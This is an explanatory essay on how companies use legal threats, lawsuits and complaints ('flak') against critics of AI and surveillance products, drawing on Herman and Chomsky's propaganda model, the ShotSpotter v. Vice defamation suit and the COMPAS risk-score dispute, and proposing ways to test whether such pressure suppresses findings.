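# Legal threats, complaints and campaigns against critics of AI products, and whether they decide which findings reach the public

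## What flak is and what is claimed about it

Journalists, academics and campaign groups test AI products that people already use, and some publish evidence that a product does harm or doesn't work as its maker says. Some companies respond by publishing a rebuttal. Others send lawyers' letters, sue, complain to a critic's web host, or spend money against legislators who take up the criticism. Critics of the industry say this pressure keeps findings from the public. The companies usually reply that they are correcting errors or protecting their property and their users.

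The critics' argument predates today's AI products. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky used "flak", a soldier's term for anti-aircraft fire, to mean the complaints, threats and lawsuits that discipline the American news media.

### The propaganda model and its fourth filter

Herman and Chomsky argue that American news companies cover major issues much as government and large business would wish, even though these companies are private, compete with one another, expose scandals and face no formal censor. Their "propaganda model" explains this by five filters through which news must pass. Wealthy owners run the main outlets for profit. Advertisers supply most of the income. Reporters depend on officials, companies and approved experts for their material. Powerful people punish unwelcome coverage with flak. A shared ideology, which in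 1988 was anticommunism, makes some views unacceptable. *The Propaganda Model Revisited*, Herman's 1996 restatement in Monthly Review, describes a decentralised market system in which many people and organisations act independently, so the model requires no conspiracy.

The book defines flak as "negative responses to a media statement or program". Its examples include letters, phone calls, petitions, lawsuits and bills in Congress, and flak may come from an organised body or from individuals acting alone. The definition applies whether or not the complaint is right, so it covers both a company that proves a newspaper misreported a test and one that sues to frighten the newspaper. *The Rise of Weaponized Flak in the New Media Era* (Goss, 2019) reserves the word for political harassment and excludes good-faith or merely tough criticism. *The Propaganda Model Today* (Pedro-Carañana, Broudy and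 Klaehn, 2018) extends it to the riot charges that the broadcaster Amy Goodman faced over coverage of a pipeline protest in North Dakota, which a judge rejected. The broad 1988 definition is more useful for judging a claim about causes, because an observer can record that a company responded, and how much this burdened the publisher, before deciding whether the company had a point.

Flak matters in the model because it forces staff to defend a story inside and outside the organisation, sometimes before legislators or a court, and may drive advertisers away. Herman and Chomsky cite the McCarthy years, when anticommunist campaigners pushed advertisers and broadcasters into blacklisting employees by threatening to boycott products.

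They divide flak from the powerful into direct and indirect kinds. Direct flak goes to the news organisation itself, such as a call from the White House to a news anchor, a request from the broadcasting regulator for the documents behind a programme, or a corporate sponsor's demand for time to reply or threat of retaliation. To produce indirect flak, a corporation can complain about the media to its own shareholders and employees, buy advertisements that do the same, pay for monitoring groups and think tanks that attack the press, or fund politicians who will restrain it.

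Anyone can write an angry letter, but Herman and Chomsky write that the ability to produce flak, especially costly and threatening flak, "is related to power". When Herman restated the argument in Monthly Review, he wrote that government and big firms are best placed to threaten the loss of advertising or of a television licence, and are rich enough to bring libel suits.

The 1988 book also names organisations that it says corporations sponsored to produce flak. Accuracy in Media, founded in 1969, monitored the press for liberal bias. Its annual income rose from $5,000 in 1971 to $1.5 million in the early 1980s, and at least eight oil companies contributed. The American Legal Foundation specialised in libel suits and in complaints under the Fairness Doctrine, a rule on balance in broadcasting. The Capital Legal Foundation handled General William Westmoreland's $120 million libel suit against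 the CBS network. The Media Institute and the Center for Media and Public Affairs published studies that faulted coverage of business. Freedom House, which is much older, is listed because it criticised reporters for showing too little sympathy with American foreign policy.

That last entry shows how broad the category is. A $120 million lawsuit and a critical report on war coverage both count as flak, though only the lawsuit could force a broadcaster to pay. The list also leans one way politically, but a trade union or church group that organises a boycott fits the definition just as well.

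### Punishment and anticipation

An editor may drop a story because a lawsuit seems likely, in which case no lawsuit is filed. Much of the force of the flak argument comes from this possibility, and people who use the model often treat anticipation as the main way flak works. The 1988 text briefly supports them. Herman and Chomsky write that when people in the media expect certain facts or positions to draw flak, "this prospect can be a deterrent", and that Accuracy in Media conditions the press to expect trouble and higher costs.

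Their fullest illustration concerns Turkey and Poland in the early 1980s, when both governments were repressing trade unions. An American outlet that featured the Turkish case would have had to spend more on finding and checking sources, would have drawn flak from government, business and the monitoring groups, and would have stood nearly alone. The US government welcomed reports on Poland, so an outlet that ran them faced none of these problems. Their argument is about incentives, and they name no editor who considered the Turkish story and dropped it.

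Supporters of the model have since disagreed over whether anyone needs to observe the filters at work, in *The Propaganda Model and Black Boxes?* (Klaehn, Godler and colleagues, 2018). Yigal Godler, a media scholar at Groningen, argued that in routine coverage journalists and editors know what their employers expect and go along with it because this is the rational way to keep a job and win promotion. He added that they find their justifications afterwards.

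Goss reads the fourth filter as more reactive, with flak starting when the other filters fail and an unwelcome report gets out. The two readings are compatible if editors learn from each punished report what to expect when they publish the next one. They require different evidence, however, because punishment can be traced through letters and court files, while only testimony or internal documents can show that editors held back a report because they expected flak. Lawsuits against critics therefore mostly concern findings that did reach the public, and counting them reveals little about how many others did not.

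In *The Propaganda Model after 20 Years*, an interview with Mullen (2009), Herman and Chomsky said flak had "very likely" become a stronger constraint than it was in 1988. They pointed to more aggressive governments and to right-wing talk shows and blogs, but gave no measurements.

### Objections to the model, as they concern flak

Few scholars deny that flak exists. Even Lang and Lang (2004), who are among the propaganda model's sharper critics, doubted in *Noam Chomsky and the Manufacture of Consent for American Foreign Policy* that many readers would seriously dispute its filters. Scholars disagree instead about what the model can prove.

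One complaint is that the model is hard to falsify because its supporters can fit almost any result to it. Chomsky predicted that scholars would shut the model out of discussion whatever its merits: "If invalid, it may be dismissed; if valid it will be dismissed." Klaehn and Mullen (2010), in *The Propaganda Model and Sociology*, treat the prediction as confirmed. They cite Mullen's survey of 3,053 articles published in ten media and communication journals between 1988 and 2007, which found that 79 referred to the model, mostly by listing the book in a bibliography. They also cite the international relations scholars Eric Herring and Piers Robinson, who attribute the silence to flak. Herring and Robinson argue that universities belong to the same network of corporate and state power as the media, and that flak discourages academics from work that is hostile to elites.

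Academics would ignore a weak model too, so their neglect doesn't show whether the model is true. A claim about AI can have the same problem. If its supporters count every missing finding as a success for flak and every published one as an exception, no evidence could count against it.

Defenders answer that the model makes testable predictions about the content of news. If American media gave equal attention to the victims of allied and hostile governments, that would count against the model. Godler adds Herman's objection that critics have never shown the model could explain opposite outcomes equally well. This is a fair defence of the model as a whole but a weaker defence of its claims about flak, because the five filters mostly push coverage in the same direction, so lopsided coverage cannot show which filter caused it. Klaehn (2009) writes in *The Propaganda Model* that how the filters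 operate depends on time and place. Oliver Boyd-Barrett, a media scholar who accepts the model's basic premises, complained that it offers no method for weighing one filter against another.

In the debate that Klaehn and colleagues published, Andrew Mullen, another defender of the model, calls the claim that five filters shape coverage its possible "Achilles' heel". A researcher can see reliance on official sources by counting who is quoted in an article. The influence of flak, advertising and ownership is not visible in the text, and an article that omits a company's failings looks the same whether the cause was a lawyer's letter, an advertiser or a shortage of reporters. Mullen wants evidence from the journalists and editors who handled the story. He concedes that they may refuse access, distort the truth, or have absorbed the constraints so fully that they no longer notice them.

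Godler thinks this asks too much, because physicists also explain what they see by things they cannot see directly, such as gravitation or dark matter. The facts behind the filters, that businesses seek profit and media firms need advertisers, are far less disputed than those. Jeffery Klaehn agrees that nobody should have to extract admissions, and Herman had earlier dismissed the question of intent as "an unmeasurable red herring" in Monthly Review.

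The comparison with physics doesn't fully support Godler's argument. As he says himself, physicists work out the consequences of unseen things in detail, often with great precision, but nobody has worked out how many stories a given amount of flak should suppress. Companies plainly do threaten critics, as Godler says, but trivial facts about business don't show how much those threats change. Tom Mills, a sociologist in the same debate, suggests a more practical approach, in which comparative studies can show how ownership or revenue affects reporting, and archival or investigative work can uncover flak.

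Direct evidence of pressure sometimes surfaces, but it may not be evidence of flak. Godler describes doctoral research by Marsha Coleman on coverage of the killing of the South African activist Steve Biko. By his account, Coleman interviewed both the editor and a journalist who had been taken off the subject under editorial pressure, and the material was then cut from the dissertation under faculty pressure. If the account is right, it shows that an editor interfered. It would be a case of flak only if an outside complaint lay behind the editor's decision, and the account does not establish that.

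The remaining objection, from Lang and Lang, is that the model treats news as finished material which gatekeepers either pass or block. In practice, reporters bargain with sources and then with editors, and editors bargain with publishers. Some owners accept a financial risk for a story they believe in, and some journalists have enough prestige to get their version out. A legal threat affects this bargaining at one stage but does not determine the result. Sparks, in *Extending and Refining the Propaganda Model*, sympathises with the model but finds the original version not sensitive enough to the pressures involved. According to Klaehn and Mullen, Sparks argues in part that journalists are wage earners who sometimes resist their managers and owners.

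Herman and Chomsky (2004), in *Reply to Kurt and Gladys Engel Lang*, answered that the model deals explicitly with flak and with the selection of news, and that a reporter's own explanations matter far less than the pattern of what appears. Joan Pedro-Carañana offers a better reply in the debate by Klaehn and colleagues, citing newsroom research, including work by the sociologist Herbert Gans, which found that journalists regard commercial pressure and fear of flak as limits on their autonomy. This is evidence that journalists anticipate flak, but it does not show how many stories they abandon because of it.

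The Langs fault the model for assuming that the information its filters remove already exists in publishable form. This criticism applies to research on AI, because a finding about an AI product exists only after someone has gained access to the product, tested it and written up the result. Pressure that stopped this work would leave editors with no draft to reject, so a study of newsrooms alone would miss it.

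### A strong claim and a weak one

Applied to AI, the argument concerns critical findings, which are published or publishable results indicating that a deployed system or its maker's conduct causes harm, or that the system doesn't work as claimed. A deployed system is an AI product already used by customers, public agencies or the general public. The strong version of the argument is that flak largely determines which critical findings become public, and the weak version is that it removes or delays some of them.

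The weak and strong forms of the claim need very different evidence. A few well-documented cases would establish the weak form, if in each one the finding existed or was under way and only the pressure stopped or slowed it. The strong form is about proportions, so it requires some idea of how many findings go missing, and reason to think that flak accounts for more of them than the other filters do, or than ordinary obstacles such as a lack of data or money.

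The strong form also goes further than the model it borrows from. Herman and Chomsky made flak one of five filters that reinforce one another, and Goss remarks that they gave it relatively little attention when they introduced the model. They expected the filters to work best where elites agree and the public is disorganised. Herman acknowledged in Monthly Review that well-organised labour, human rights or environmental campaigns against abusive local businesses can sometimes win favourable coverage. AI companies have commercial rivals and opponents in legislatures, so under the model their critics should find it easier to get coverage than critics of a popular war.

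### The legal terms

Much of the flak in disputes over technology takes a legal form. The mildest form is the cease-and-desist letter, in which a lawyer demands that someone stop doing something, usually under threat of a lawsuit. The letter is not binding on its own, but a careful recipient has to pay for legal advice, which a large newspaper can afford more easily than a graduate student.

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, and it can be served on people who are not parties to the lawsuit. A campaign group may therefore have to search its files and hand over correspondence even if nobody in the case has accused it of anything.

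A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit meant more to burden or silence a speaker than to win. The label is easy to apply but hard to prove because it depends on the plaintiff's purpose, and a plaintiff with a poor case may sincerely believe in it. An anti-SLAPP law lets a court dismiss such a suit early and often makes the plaintiff pay the costs.

In American libel law, a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The Supreme Court set this test for public officials in 1964 and soon extended it to public figures. The test makes these suits hard to win, but a publisher may still spend heavily defending one before a court rules.

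Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when people give up lawful research or speech because they fear the consequences. This is close to Herman and Chomsky's idea that the prospect of flak can deter people, except that a chilling effect covers only lawful work. Some countries protect people with a right of reply, which entitles them to have their own version of disputed facts published. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith research from lawsuits or account bans.

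Several of the best-documented disputes involve surveillance, data or social media companies, and they apply to AI models only by analogy. Letters, lawsuits and subpoenas work the same way whatever the defendant has criticised, but access to evidence can differ a good deal. A social media company holds the data that outside researchers need and can cut off their access, whereas anyone with an account can question a public chatbot unless the company closes the account.

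## How to tell flak from a fair rebuttal or a valid legal claim

Herman and Chomsky define flak broadly enough to include both a letter pointing out a wrong street address and a lawsuit meant to bankrupt a magazine. Anyone who blames flak for keeping a finding from the public therefore needs to know how much of the company's response corrected a mistake and how much only made publishing more expensive.

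### Five questions about a response

The first test is whether the company names a specific error. A useful objection identifies the sentence, explains what is wrong with it and includes evidence, such as a court record or a recalculation. If a lawyer simply calls a whole article false and misleading, an editor has nothing to correct. Even a specific objection can be wrong, so someone still has to check it.

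Another test is whether the remedy a company demands is in proportion to the error. A company can fairly ask a publisher to correct a wrong figure, or to give it space to answer an interpretation it disputes. The data company Palantir sought roughly the latter when it sued a news outlet for a right of reply. A company that wants a whole investigation withdrawn over one wrong date is asking for too much. Demands for money are harder to judge, because a correction printed months later won't bring back a lost contract. Damages can compensate for that kind of loss, but the sum has to bear some relation to a loss the company can show.

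The choice of target matters because few people can fix a mistake. A publisher can correct its article, but a source can only stop talking, an advertiser can only stop paying, and a web host can only take the page down. A company that sues a reporter personally, when the employer could make the correction, is pressuring someone who has less money to fight the case.

Another consideration is how much the challenge costs the publisher. A letter with the relevant document attached is often enough to obtain a correction, and a lawsuit costs the publisher far more. A lawsuit is easier to justify after the publisher has refused a well-documented request.

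A final test is whether the company drops its demand once the publisher has fixed the error. It may still have a fair claim for losses it suffered before the correction. But if it goes on to demand the removal of passages it hasn't shown to be wrong, concern for accuracy no longer explains its conduct.

None of these questions is about why the company acted. An executive who wants an accurate article and one who wants no article may send the same letter, and many executives presumably want both. The internal messages that might show the motive rarely become public. A commercial interest in better coverage proves little, because nearly every criticized company has one.

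A court ruling can't replace the five questions either. Under the actual malice standard, a publisher can be wrong about a public figure and still win, so a company may lose a lawsuit over a real error. A company with a valid claim can also pursue it in a needlessly punishing way. So a response can be flak and still be partly right.

### ShotSpotter's suit against Vice

ShotSpotter, a California company now called SoundThinking, sells police departments networks of microphones meant to detect gunfire. Software filters out noises such as fireworks and helicopters, employees listen to what remains, and the police usually receive an alert within about a minute.

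In July 2021 Motherboard, Vice Media's technology section, examined how this data reached criminal trials. Its article *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* cited court records from three prosecutions and reported that ShotSpotter's analysts "frequently modify alerts at the request of police departments".

The most damaging accusation concerned Michael Williams, whom Chicago prosecutors had charged with murder. Vice, citing a motion by Williams's public defender, reported that the sensors had placed the sound a mile from the alleged scene and that the software had classified it as a firework. An analyst relabelled it as a gunshot. Months later, according to the original article, another analyst moved the coordinates to a spot near where a camera had recorded Williams's car. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence after the defence asked for a hearing on its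 scientific validity.

In Rochester, New York, ShotSpotter's software attributed the sounds to a helicopter. After police contacted the company, an analyst identified four gunshots. Paul Greene, a ShotSpotter engineer, then looked for more at the police's request and found a fifth. In another Chicago case, Greene found five shots beyond the two in the initial alert, again after a police request. Motherboard's editor-in-chief, Jason Koebler, promoted the article on Twitter by claiming that police were asking ShotSpotter to "fabricate gunshots from thin air".

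ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking, sued Vice Media in Delaware that October. It sought $100 million in punitive damages, $100 million for the fall in the company's value, $50 million for expected lost profits, $50 million in general damages, and $100,000 for the cost of fighting what it called a disinformation campaign. The total, just over $300 million, was about five times its 2021 revenue. In its annual filing, the company reported that revenue had grown 27% that year to $58.2 million, but also told investors that negative publicity had made customers more hesitant. Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, said in The Daily Beast's *Vice Hit With $300M Suit From Controversial Surveillance Company* that the coverage had also pushed down the share price. Some loss is plausible, but the sales growth fits poorly with a claim of this size.

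ShotSpotter's complaint against Vice ran to 413 pages, according to Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Defamation Suit Brought By ShotSpotter Against Vice Media*. ShotSpotter challenged 15 statements: eleven from the article, three tweets by Koebler and one passage from a podcast. It also faulted Vice for leaving out favourable facts, including that ShotSpotter has a Black chief executive.

ShotSpotter and Vice disagree about what Vice knew and when. The Hill's *ShotSpotter files $300M defamation suit against Vice Media* reports the company's claims that Motherboard left out evidence it was offered before publication, and that the company afterwards asked several times for corrections or a full retraction. When it announced the suit, ShotSpotter (2021) said it had given Vice court records that disproved the story and had sued only after Vice refused to retract it. Vice told the court that before publication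 the company had told it only that courts had admitted ShotSpotter evidence in 190 cases, and that the company raised all its factual objections later.

### Why the judge dismissed the suit

On 30 June 2022, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court dismissed *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* on two separate grounds, only one of which concerned Vice's state of mind.

Rennie first found that none of the 15 statements was defamatory. The passages about altered alerts were a fair report of court proceedings, which California law protects, because Greene had testified that employees changed a classification on a customer's instruction "all the time". Koebler's tweets were opinion, because they linked to the material behind them and readers could judge it. Rennie held that the remaining statements were substantially true or opinion, but accepted that some oversimplified events or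 lacked context.

The dispute depends largely on the word "alter". Rennie took it in its dictionary sense, to make something different, which covers both honest correction and fabrication. ShotSpotter objected to the word in the sense of fabrication. It says a forensic review is simply more thorough than an instant alert and will sometimes find shots the alert missed. Greene's testimony shows that police ask for these reviews and that results change afterwards, but not that analysts changed results to please the police.

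The second ground was actual malice. ShotSpotter did not dispute that it was a public figure, so it had to show that the people responsible for each statement knew it was false or seriously doubted it. It argued that Vice had the court records and misrepresented them. Rennie contrasted this with a California case in which a writer read an arrest report that listed other charges, then said the man had a drunk-driving conviction. Vice had seen no such "hard evidence" against its own story, and Rennie wrote that "sloppy reporting does not establish recklessness". Six months earlier, the same court had let the voting-machine company Dominion proceed against Fox News, partly because Dominion alleged that Fox had contrary evidence from the Justice Department and election experts when it broadcast its claims.

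ShotSpotter also cited Vice's profit motive, its preconceived storyline and its refusal to retract as signs of malice. Rennie answered that most news articles could then be accused of the same thing. That reasoning should protect ShotSpotter too. It stood to gain from gentler coverage, and The Daily Beast described its law firm, Clare Locke, as notorious in the media for aggressive defamation work, but neither fact proves that the company sued to silence anyone.

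### What Vice got wrong

The claim about the moved coordinates was false. The Associated Press, which had also covered the Williams case, published its own correction in March 2022, before the dismissal. In *Clarification BC AP Investigation Tracked Story* (2022), the agency explained that ShotSpotter had now supplied the full original alert. The street address had changed between the alert and the later forensic report, but the maps and GPS coordinates in both pointed to the same intersection. The company said the coordinates fell inside a large park whose official address is about a mile away. IPVM, a publication that covers the security industry, put the two sets of coordinates about 23 metres apart in *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations*.

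IPVM also pointed out that the change from firework to gunshot happened during routine human review, before the police received the alert, so the police could not have asked for it. To explain the withdrawn evidence, ShotSpotter said it had told the prosecutor that its evidence could not support his or her theory that the shot was fired inside the victim's car, because its sensors cannot detect gunshots inside a car. IPVM still found the lack of independent testing troubling.

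Vice added an editor's note to its article in the summer of 2022. In it, Vice acknowledged that ShotSpotter had not moved the gunfire by a mile, and clarified that the Rochester jury had heard an edited copy of the deleted recording. Vice kept the headline, the section headed "A pattern of alterations" and Greene's testimony.

On 2 August ShotSpotter (2022) announced that Vice had "retracted the core allegations", and Clark said the corrections had "vindicated the truth at the heart of our complaint". ShotSpotter and Clark are right about the Williams coordinates, and that correction matters because moving a gunshot to match a suspect's car would be fabricating evidence in a murder case. But they overstate how much of the article was retracted, because Vice did not withdraw its report that analysts revise alerts after police requests.

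In the ruling, Rennie treated the Williams passage as substantially true, noting that the location "was in fact changed". Vice soon conceded in a correction that the coordinates had not moved, so the dismissal was not proof that the article was accurate.

### Applying the questions to ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter does fairly well on three of the five questions. It correctly identified a specific error, though it bundled that with complaints about opinions and omissions. It sued the publisher, not Koebler or the reporter, Todd Feathers. After the editor's note, the company, now called SoundThinking, wrote that the dispute "has finally come to an end," even though the headline remained. That last point deserves less weight because the company had already lost in court and had little left to pursue.

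The remedy ShotSpotter sought and the cost to Vice count heavily against the lawsuit. An editor willing to read a copy of the alert could correct a set of coordinates, but ShotSpotter demanded $300 million over 15 statements, a third of it in punitive damages. Vice won but still had to pay for its own defence because, as Techdirt explains, Delaware's law against suits meant to silence critics was too narrow to cover the case.

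ShotSpotter's dispute with the Associated Press suggests that the lawsuit wasn't needed to get the correction. ShotSpotter didn't sue the agency. It published a rebuttal, which SoundThinking still displays, with four objections, including that its alert had not led to Williams's arrest and that people, not an algorithm, make the final classification. ShotSpotter later supplied the alert, and the agency clarified its story. At the same time, the agency fixed two other mistakes, one about a lawyer's role and one about a California judge who had first excluded ShotSpotter evidence and later admitted it.

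The comparison is imperfect, because the suit against Vice was pending throughout and other outlets knew about it. In *Associated Press Joins Growing List of Media Outlets* (2022), ShotSpotter named five more publications that had changed their coverage, including the Daily Mail and The Register, and reported the changes to the court. The Daily Beast added a note to its summary of the story after the company's lawyers sent it court documents. Editors may have been responding to the documents, to the risk of being sued next, or to both. If ShotSpotter sent Vice the same records before suing, Vice passed up an easy chance to correct the article, and the case for going to court is stronger. The suit is best classed as flak that contained a valid correction.

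### A dispute fought by argument

Northpointe, which made a risk score called COMPAS, responded to criticism very differently. Judges and other officials use the score to help decide who goes free before trial and who gets a lighter sentence. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained scores for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had been labeled higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%).

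Northpointe reanalysed the data and published a 37-page critique. In *Response to ProPublica*, a statement introducing the critique, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It mainly argued that a higher-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. ProPublica agreed, putting the figure at about 60% for each, but stood by its finding.

Both sides could be right because they were measuring different things. Suppose a tool sorts two groups of 100 people, and members of Group A reoffend more often.

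| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high-risk label | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, how many reoffend | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| People with a low-risk label | 50 | 75 |
| Of these, how many reoffend | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| Of these, how many had a high-risk label | 20 (33%) | 10 (14%) |

A judge can rely on a high-risk label equally in either group, which is how Northpointe defines fairness. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive the label in Group A, which is the unfairness ProPublica reported. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score may look unbiased to the person passing sentence and biased to the defendant.

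The conflict is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove right, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. The share of harmless people who get a high-risk label is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If *v* is the same in both groups but *p* differs, the groups can't have both the same false-alarm rate and the same *t* unless the tool makes no false alarms or catches nobody. Applying Group A's error rates to Group B would equalise the errors, but a high-risk label would then be right about 49% of the time in Group B, compared with 60% in Group A.

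The example also weakens another of ProPublica's arguments, that the tool rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk when 51% reoffended, but only 35% of white defendants when 39% did. The invented tool has the same pattern, labeling 50 people in Group A, where 40 reoffend, and 25 in Group B, where 30 do, even though its labels are equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's stronger evidence was a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for reoffending, criminal history, age and gender. Northpointe argued that the regression models were misspecified, and the example can't settle whether they were.

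Northpointe and ProPublica argued over details as small as individual records. Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false alarms. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the racial gap widened when it counted only high scores, with Black defendants who didn't reoffend three times as likely as white ones to receive them. It conceded that four of 10,985 cases had overlapping time intervals, but said removing them changed nothing. It also accused Northpointe of smoothing a graph in a way that hid differences between the groups.

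Answering Northpointe's 37 pages of statistics took up ProPublica's staff time, so even this response counts as flak under the 1988 definition. But Northpointe told ProPublica publicly which steps it thought were wrong, and ProPublica could answer without a lawyer. Both sides also had the same data, which helped. The argument over Williams lasted longer than it needed to partly because reporters had a defence motion but not the full alert.

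### Two ways to misclassify a response

One mistake is to call every objection flak. Techdirt's account of the dismissal called the suit "bogus" and Vice's reporting accurate. It didn't mention the coordinates, although the Associated Press had published its clarification months before. The usual sign is that a writer discusses the size of the demand and who won but never goes through the alleged errors one at a time.

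The opposite mistake is to treat a lawsuit as a correction because a correction followed it. *Vice Media Walks Back Claims of ShotSpotter Altering Evidence* (2022), an article in the trade magazine Security Sales & Integration, repeated ShotSpotter's statement that Vice had retracted its core allegations. The article also printed Vice's editor's note in full, but the note covers only one location and one recording. People who make this mistake tend to rely on the company's summary of a correction instead of its wording, and they don't ask which original claims the publisher still stands behind.

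## How to test whether flak kept a finding from the public

Most of Vice's article stayed up after ShotSpotter sued, so the lawsuit didn't take the article's main finding away from the public. But if another newsroom read about the lawsuit and quietly dropped a similar story, its readers would never have known. Anyone who claims that flak kept a finding from the public is comparing what people know with what they would have known without the pressure. Nobody can observe the latter, so a test has to estimate it.

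### Four stages between a harm and the public

For a finding to reach the public, someone has to study the product and publish the result. Journalists, legislators or other researchers then have to pick it up, because few people read a technical report on its author's website. The publication also has to stay available. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe a related sequence, from informal suspicion of harm, through evidence of cause and effect, to proposals for fixing the harm. They argue that companies can exert influence at every step.

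Flak can act at any of the four stages. A researcher may avoid a company that is known for suing, a university's lawyers may hold back a paper, an editor may decline to repeat another outlet's accusation, and a web host may take down a page. The chance that a possible finding reaches the public and stays there is

*s* × *p* × *u* × *a*,

where *s* is the chance that someone studies it, *p* the chance of publication once someone has studied it, *u* the chance that others pick it up once it is out, and *a* the chance that it then stays available. The last three are conditional probabilities, which means that each applies only to findings that got through the stage before.

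The numbers below are invented. They follow 100 possible findings through the four stages, with the rate for each stage in brackets.

| | No flak | Flak | Costlier data, no flak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone studies it | 50 (0.5) | 40 (0.4) | 40 (0.4) |
| Someone publishes it | 40 (0.8) | 28 (0.7) | 32 (0.8) |
| Others pick it up | 12 (0.3) | 9.2 (0.33) | 9.6 (0.3) |
| It stays available | 11.4 (0.95) | 8.8 (0.95) | 9.1 (0.95) |

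The pick-up rate rises in the flak column because a lawsuit is itself news, and reporters who ignored a study may write about it once its author is in court. Twelve findings that would have come out are missing, but someone who looked only at the published ones would see them getting more attention than before and might conclude that the lawsuits had backfired. If publicity raised the pick-up rate further, to about 43%, the total would return to 11.4 and the count would no longer show a loss, although those 12 findings would still be unpublished.

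In this example, flak and costlier data also leave almost the same number of findings that reach the public. The numbers would be identical if costlier data cut the first rate to 0.385 instead of 0.4, so you can't tell from a fall in that number which of the two caused it. Counting at each stage helps, because flak leaves 28 published findings and costlier data leaves 32. But both leave 40 studies at the first stage, and only the people who gave up the other ten could explain why they did.

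Access to data can quickly change how much research is published. In 2023 Twitter, now X, closed its programme for academics and set the price of its largest data package at $42,000 a month. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, searched eight databases for studies that used Twitter data. The number of studies had grown by a median of 25% a year from 2006 to 2023, and then fell by 13%. They expect a further decline, because much of the 2024 research probably used data collected before the change.

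Cutting off one researcher's access to data after an unwelcome paper would be flak, but a price that applies to everybody isn't, because it isn't a response to anything a critic published. The distinction is harder to apply in practice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers who depend on a company's data may hesitate to publish work based on material they collected without its permission. They could lose their access without receiving a legal threat.

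The invented figures also show how much the weak and strong claims about flak differ. Flak reduces the number of findings that reach the public by 23%, from 11.4 to 8.8, which would be a serious loss and would easily establish the weak claim. But of the 91 findings out of 100 that are missing in the flak column, almost 89 would have been missing anyway, so flak accounts for about 3% of the missing findings. A critic could accurately quote the 23%, and a company the 3%.

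The model simplifies by treating every finding as separate. If two teams discover the same fault and one report is suppressed, the public can still learn of the fault from the other. A threat that discourages a specialist can deprive the public of that person's next five studies as well as the current one.

### Why the known cases mislead

In most of the disputes that outsiders can examine, the target resisted or spoke out. Vice fought ShotSpotter in court, so there is a complaint, a ruling and press reports. A graduate student who deletes a draft after a phone call leaves no such record, and may prefer that nobody hears about it.

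This selection can make critics seem much more likely to resist than they are. Suppose a company threatens 20 critics, of whom 15 give up and five fight. The press reports all five fights, and one of the critics who gave up later tells a reporter. The public record would then show critics fighting in five of six cases, or 83%, when only 25% of those threatened did so.

A collection of notorious cases can also be biased the other way, making threats look more common than they are, because articles rarely mention that a company didn't object to a critical study. Adding more notorious cases won't correct either bias.

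Some abandoned stories come to light only when someone interviews the journalist. *Self-censorship on the rise*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, describes interviews that University of Sheffield researchers held in 2023 with 31 British journalists and editors. A journalist at Schools Week, an education newspaper, told them about a planned story on consultants' daily rates, which a government website had briefly displayed by mistake. The consulting firm threatened to seek an injunction. Fighting it would probably have cost more than £100,000 whatever the outcome, and the story never ran. This is good evidence that a threat stopped publication, though the firm may have had a fair claim to confidentiality because the website had released the figures in error.

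A survey can have the same problem, because people choose whether to answer. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 112 people who investigate or report on computer security (90 researchers and 22 journalists). They recruited respondents through their own websites and social media. Among respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. That result may not be typical, because someone who left the field after a threat was unlikely to see the invitation, and someone with a story to tell was more likely to accept it. Retractions are also a poor measure of the effect of threats, since 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work, including some who had never received one. These fears included threats from criminals as well as from lawyers, so the 44% isn't a measure of corporate flak.

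Leaked documents raise the same difficulty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues believe that technology companies probably hold much more internal research on harm than has leaked. They may well be right, but we can't tell from a leak how much more. Burying an internal study also differs from flak, because no outsider has yet published anything for the company to answer.

### What flak predicts that other explanations don't

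A gap in coverage by itself is consistent with almost any explanation. Testing whether flak caused it requires looking for outcomes that flak would produce but a shortage of data, money or public interest would not.

If flak keeps findings from the public, a company known for threatening or suing its critics should have fewer critical findings published about it than a company with similar products, a similar number of users and equally accessible data. Reputation is a better measure than the number of legal letters a company is sending now, because a company that everyone fears may not need to send any. However, a company may sue often because reporters have often been wrong about it, which complicates the comparison.

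Timing is another test. If an outlet has written about a company every month and stops just after a lawyer's letter arrives, the letter is a more likely cause than a shortage of reporters, which would reduce its other coverage too. Delays count as well as cancellations. One security researcher told Doe and Whittaker about publishing late after a legal threat because the researcher's employer did not want to fight it.

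The same threat should also deter a poor target more than a rich one. An editor-in-chief told the Sheffield researchers that sending a stern letter to a local newspaper that can't afford a lawsuit is a well-known trick, and that the paper then apologises and retracts whether or not the claim would have survived in court. A media lawyer told them that even a fairly simple British libel case can cost the defendant £1 million in their own legal fees. Small newsrooms publish fewer investigations anyway, so the test should compare how far each newsroom's coverage of AI companies falls after a threat.

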